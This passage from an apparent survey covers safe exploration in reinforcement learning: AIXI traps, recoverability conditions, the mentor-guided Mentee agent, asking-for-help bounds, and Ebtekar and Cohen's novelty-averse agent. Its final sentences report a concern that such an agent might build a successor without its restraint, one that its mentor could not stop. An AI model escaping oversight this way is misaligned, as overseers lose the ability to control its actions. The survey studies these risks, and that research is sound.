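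An agent can also be at risk even if it does not keep exploring. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that AIXI's prior may either keep it out of traps or steer it into them. An agent that stops exploring avoids the theorem's conclusion, but it could destroy itself before it stops.

A designer could instead shorten the list of environments. In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter objected that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they don't need to explore as if the laws might. This is a fair objection to the first premise, because the proof fails if the environment with the hidden heaven isn't on the list. Cohen replied that people are only "pretty sure" about physics, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

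Another commenter asked why the paper didn't recommend Bayes-optimality. Cohen answered that this standard depends too much on the prior to ensure a good balance between learning and safety. A third suggestion was to compare the agent only with the best algorithm in a restricted class, but the commenter who made it noted that even the class of fast algorithms includes one that picks the best answer by luck.

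### When every mistake can be repaired

Most of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake. In finite decision problems, this usually means that the agent can get from any state to any other. Leike and colleagues use a condition that also applies to general environments:

sup over π of | E_π∗[V∗(μ | h)] − E_π[V∗(μ | h)] | → 0 as t grows

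Here h is the history up to step t, and π∗ is the optimal policy for μ. The formula compares an agent that has always followed π∗ with one that follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to π∗. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their expected future rewards disappears. An environment is not recoverable if an agent can be destroyed and earn nothing afterward, while one that had always followed π∗ could still expect good rewards. The destruction theorem remains true in recoverable environments, but only because agents cannot be destroyed in this way there.

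The discount weights must also be positive and never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than time. If the horizon grew in proportion to the agent's age, the agent might repeatedly spend a fixed share of the horizon exploring, and so lose a fixed share of its total reward.

Under these conditions, Leike and colleagues proved that any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret. Recoverability makes the best value from the agent's own history approach the best value it could have had by acting well from the start. Asymptotic optimality brings the agent's value close to that. After some step t₀, its discounted expected rewards are therefore less than ε below those of any other policy. A lemma converts this into a bound on the undiscounted loss by step m:

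t₀ + ε · (m − t₀ + 1) + H · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε)

where H is the effective horizon at step m. With t₀ = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the horizon is 459 steps and the bound after a million steps is about 11,500, or just over 1% of the maximum reward. The theorem doesn't reveal how large t₀ is.

When mistakes are irreversible, even the optimal policy for discounted reward can have regret that grows in proportion to time. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the example of a delivery robot with two routes. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route earns 80. Over an unlimited life, the direct route has an expected total of about 8,900 points, which the safe route exceeds after 112 trips. But if each trip is discounted by a factor of 0.9 relative to the one before, the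 direct route is worth about 817 points and the safe one 800. The optimal discounted policy therefore takes the direct route, even though the risk is known and the robot will eventually be destroyed.

Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption that every mistake is recoverable with the common assumption that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm designed for bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse when the noise is different, but an algorithm that assumes every mistake is recoverable can fail catastrophically when one isn't, because it does nothing to avoid irreversible mistakes.

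### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. The mentor may be a person or a trusted program, and need not be close to optimal. On all other steps, Mentee takes the Bayes-optimal action for task reward.

Mentee has a prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies, both with finite entropy. It updates its beliefs about the mentor only when the mentor acts. Let V_IG(m, k) be the information about both that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of the mentor's control. It defers to the mentor with probability

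β = Σ over m ≥ 1 of Σ over k from 0 to m − 1 of 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · V_IG(m, k)}

where η is a constant and the sum leaves out starting points before the agent's first step. The fractions 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to 1, as in Inq's rule. If Mentee expected 0.5 bits per step from mentorship of every length and starting point, with η = 0.1, it would defer with probability 0.05. Inq plans its own most informative expedition, whereas Mentee estimates only what it would learn by watching the mentor.

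Two guarantees hold with probability 1 if the effective horizon is bounded, the true environment is on Mentee's list and so is the mentor's policy:

- The probability of deferring, β, approaches zero.
- Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, up to an error that approaches zero.

As in the proof for Inq, the supply of information is finite, so β approaches zero and Mentee's predictions about the mentor's policy become accurate. Mentee also predicts the results of its own policy accurately, because it observes them. It chooses the policy with the higher estimated value, so it can't keep doing worse than the mentor. It may do better, because it can use what it has learned in ways the mentor wouldn't.

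Mentee doesn't have to try everything, because its guarantee doesn't cover rewards that neither it nor the mentor has found. But its exploration is only as safe as the mentor. If the mentor can recognise every dangerous action, Cohen and colleagues think it is better to have the mentor veto those actions. Mentee is meant for cases where the mentor avoids a complicated danger without being able to recognise it.

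The guarantee also does not prevent Mentee's own actions from leading it into a trap if it makes a mistaken prediction while pursuing reward. From inside the trap, the mentor would earn no more than Mentee, so Mentee would still count as matching the mentor.

### A maze with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10 by 10 *AIXIjs* grid world. Each tile had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Dispensers worked as in the earlier tests and were at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

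The agents used the same planning and discounting settings as in the earlier tests of Inq, except that they simulated twice as many futures per decision. The learning agents initially assigned equal probability to each tile being an empty space, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Mentee also had to learn which of the four directions the mentor might take from each tile. Each tile had 15 possible sets of directions, which made 15¹⁰⁰ possible mentors, but Mentee could treat each tile separately. It used η = 0.1.

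Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, with a reported spread of 2.5 percentage points. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Results with other random seeds were similar.

The comparison gave Mentee an advantage, since only Mentee had a guide who knew where the traps were. It shows that Mentee can use safe guidance and then outperform a guide who wanders at random. The test didn't include an ordinary Bayes-optimal agent, so it's unclear whether Mentee does better than an agent that explores little.

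### Limits on asking for help

Other researchers have sought guarantees that count every loss since the start. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Vanessa Kosoy, proves a regret bound for an agent that can ask a mentor for help, if the list contains finitely many decision problems with finitely many states. The agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take that action there. It can approach optimal reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

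That method fails if the agent never sees the same state twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume instead that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. They prove that this assumption alone isn't enough. In the worst case, any agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

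Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a tiny risk, and advice about one section gives no information about the others. If there are 10,000 sections and the wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, an agent that takes a million steps and guesses wrong on half of them has about a 4 in a million chance of surviving.

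The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this result to agents that must also earn reward. Its agent asks for help at random moments and whenever no similar past case supports the action it is considering. The paper measures regret against the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that ends up in hell while its mentor reaches heaven has nearly the largest possible regret. The paper criticises asymptotic optimality and the guarantee for Mentee for leaving out such earlier errors.

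Both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, after a million steps this is about 3% of T for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10. Reducing it to 10% for n = 10 would take 10²² steps. The agent must also see the full state and measure the similarity between situations exactly. These results show that safe learning with less and less help is possible in principle, but the guarantee is of little use when situations are complicated.

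### Fear of the unprecedented

Ebtekar and Cohen return to the class of all computable environments. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent expects good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its estimated best value falls to −1 or below. It also lets a mentor explore at random times that don't depend on information gain.

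The proof of safety reverses the "try everything" argument. For any event that has never happened, some computable environment fits all the evidence so far but pays −L forever once the event occurs, so the agent can't rule it out. If the agent gives such a disaster probability p, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1) · p. With L = 999, it therefore hands over control by the time p reaches 0.002.

An event that a short program can recognise gets a larger p. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent itself never causes an event before a mentor does, provided that

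L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a constant. This protects the agent while it pursues reward, which Mentee's guarantees don't. But each extra bit doubles the required L. For a 100-bit event, L would have to be about 10³⁰ even if C were zero.

The agent also becomes nearly as good as its best mentor, measured from the history the agent has reached, on all but roughly T^(2/3) of its first T steps. A large L weakens this guarantee because the bound on the sum of squared shortfalls includes the term 6 · (L + 1)² · T^(2/3). The sum can't exceed T, so for L = 999 the bound is uninformative until after about 2 × 10²⁰ steps.

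Supervision also declines slowly. At step t, the agent starts a period of mentor-led exploration with probability t^(−1/3), and each period lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. For γ = 0.99, mentors are still in control about 70% of the time after a million steps and 26% after a billion.

Like AIXI, the agent is not computable. It also treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may avoid a harmless achievement that its mentors could never have managed. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.
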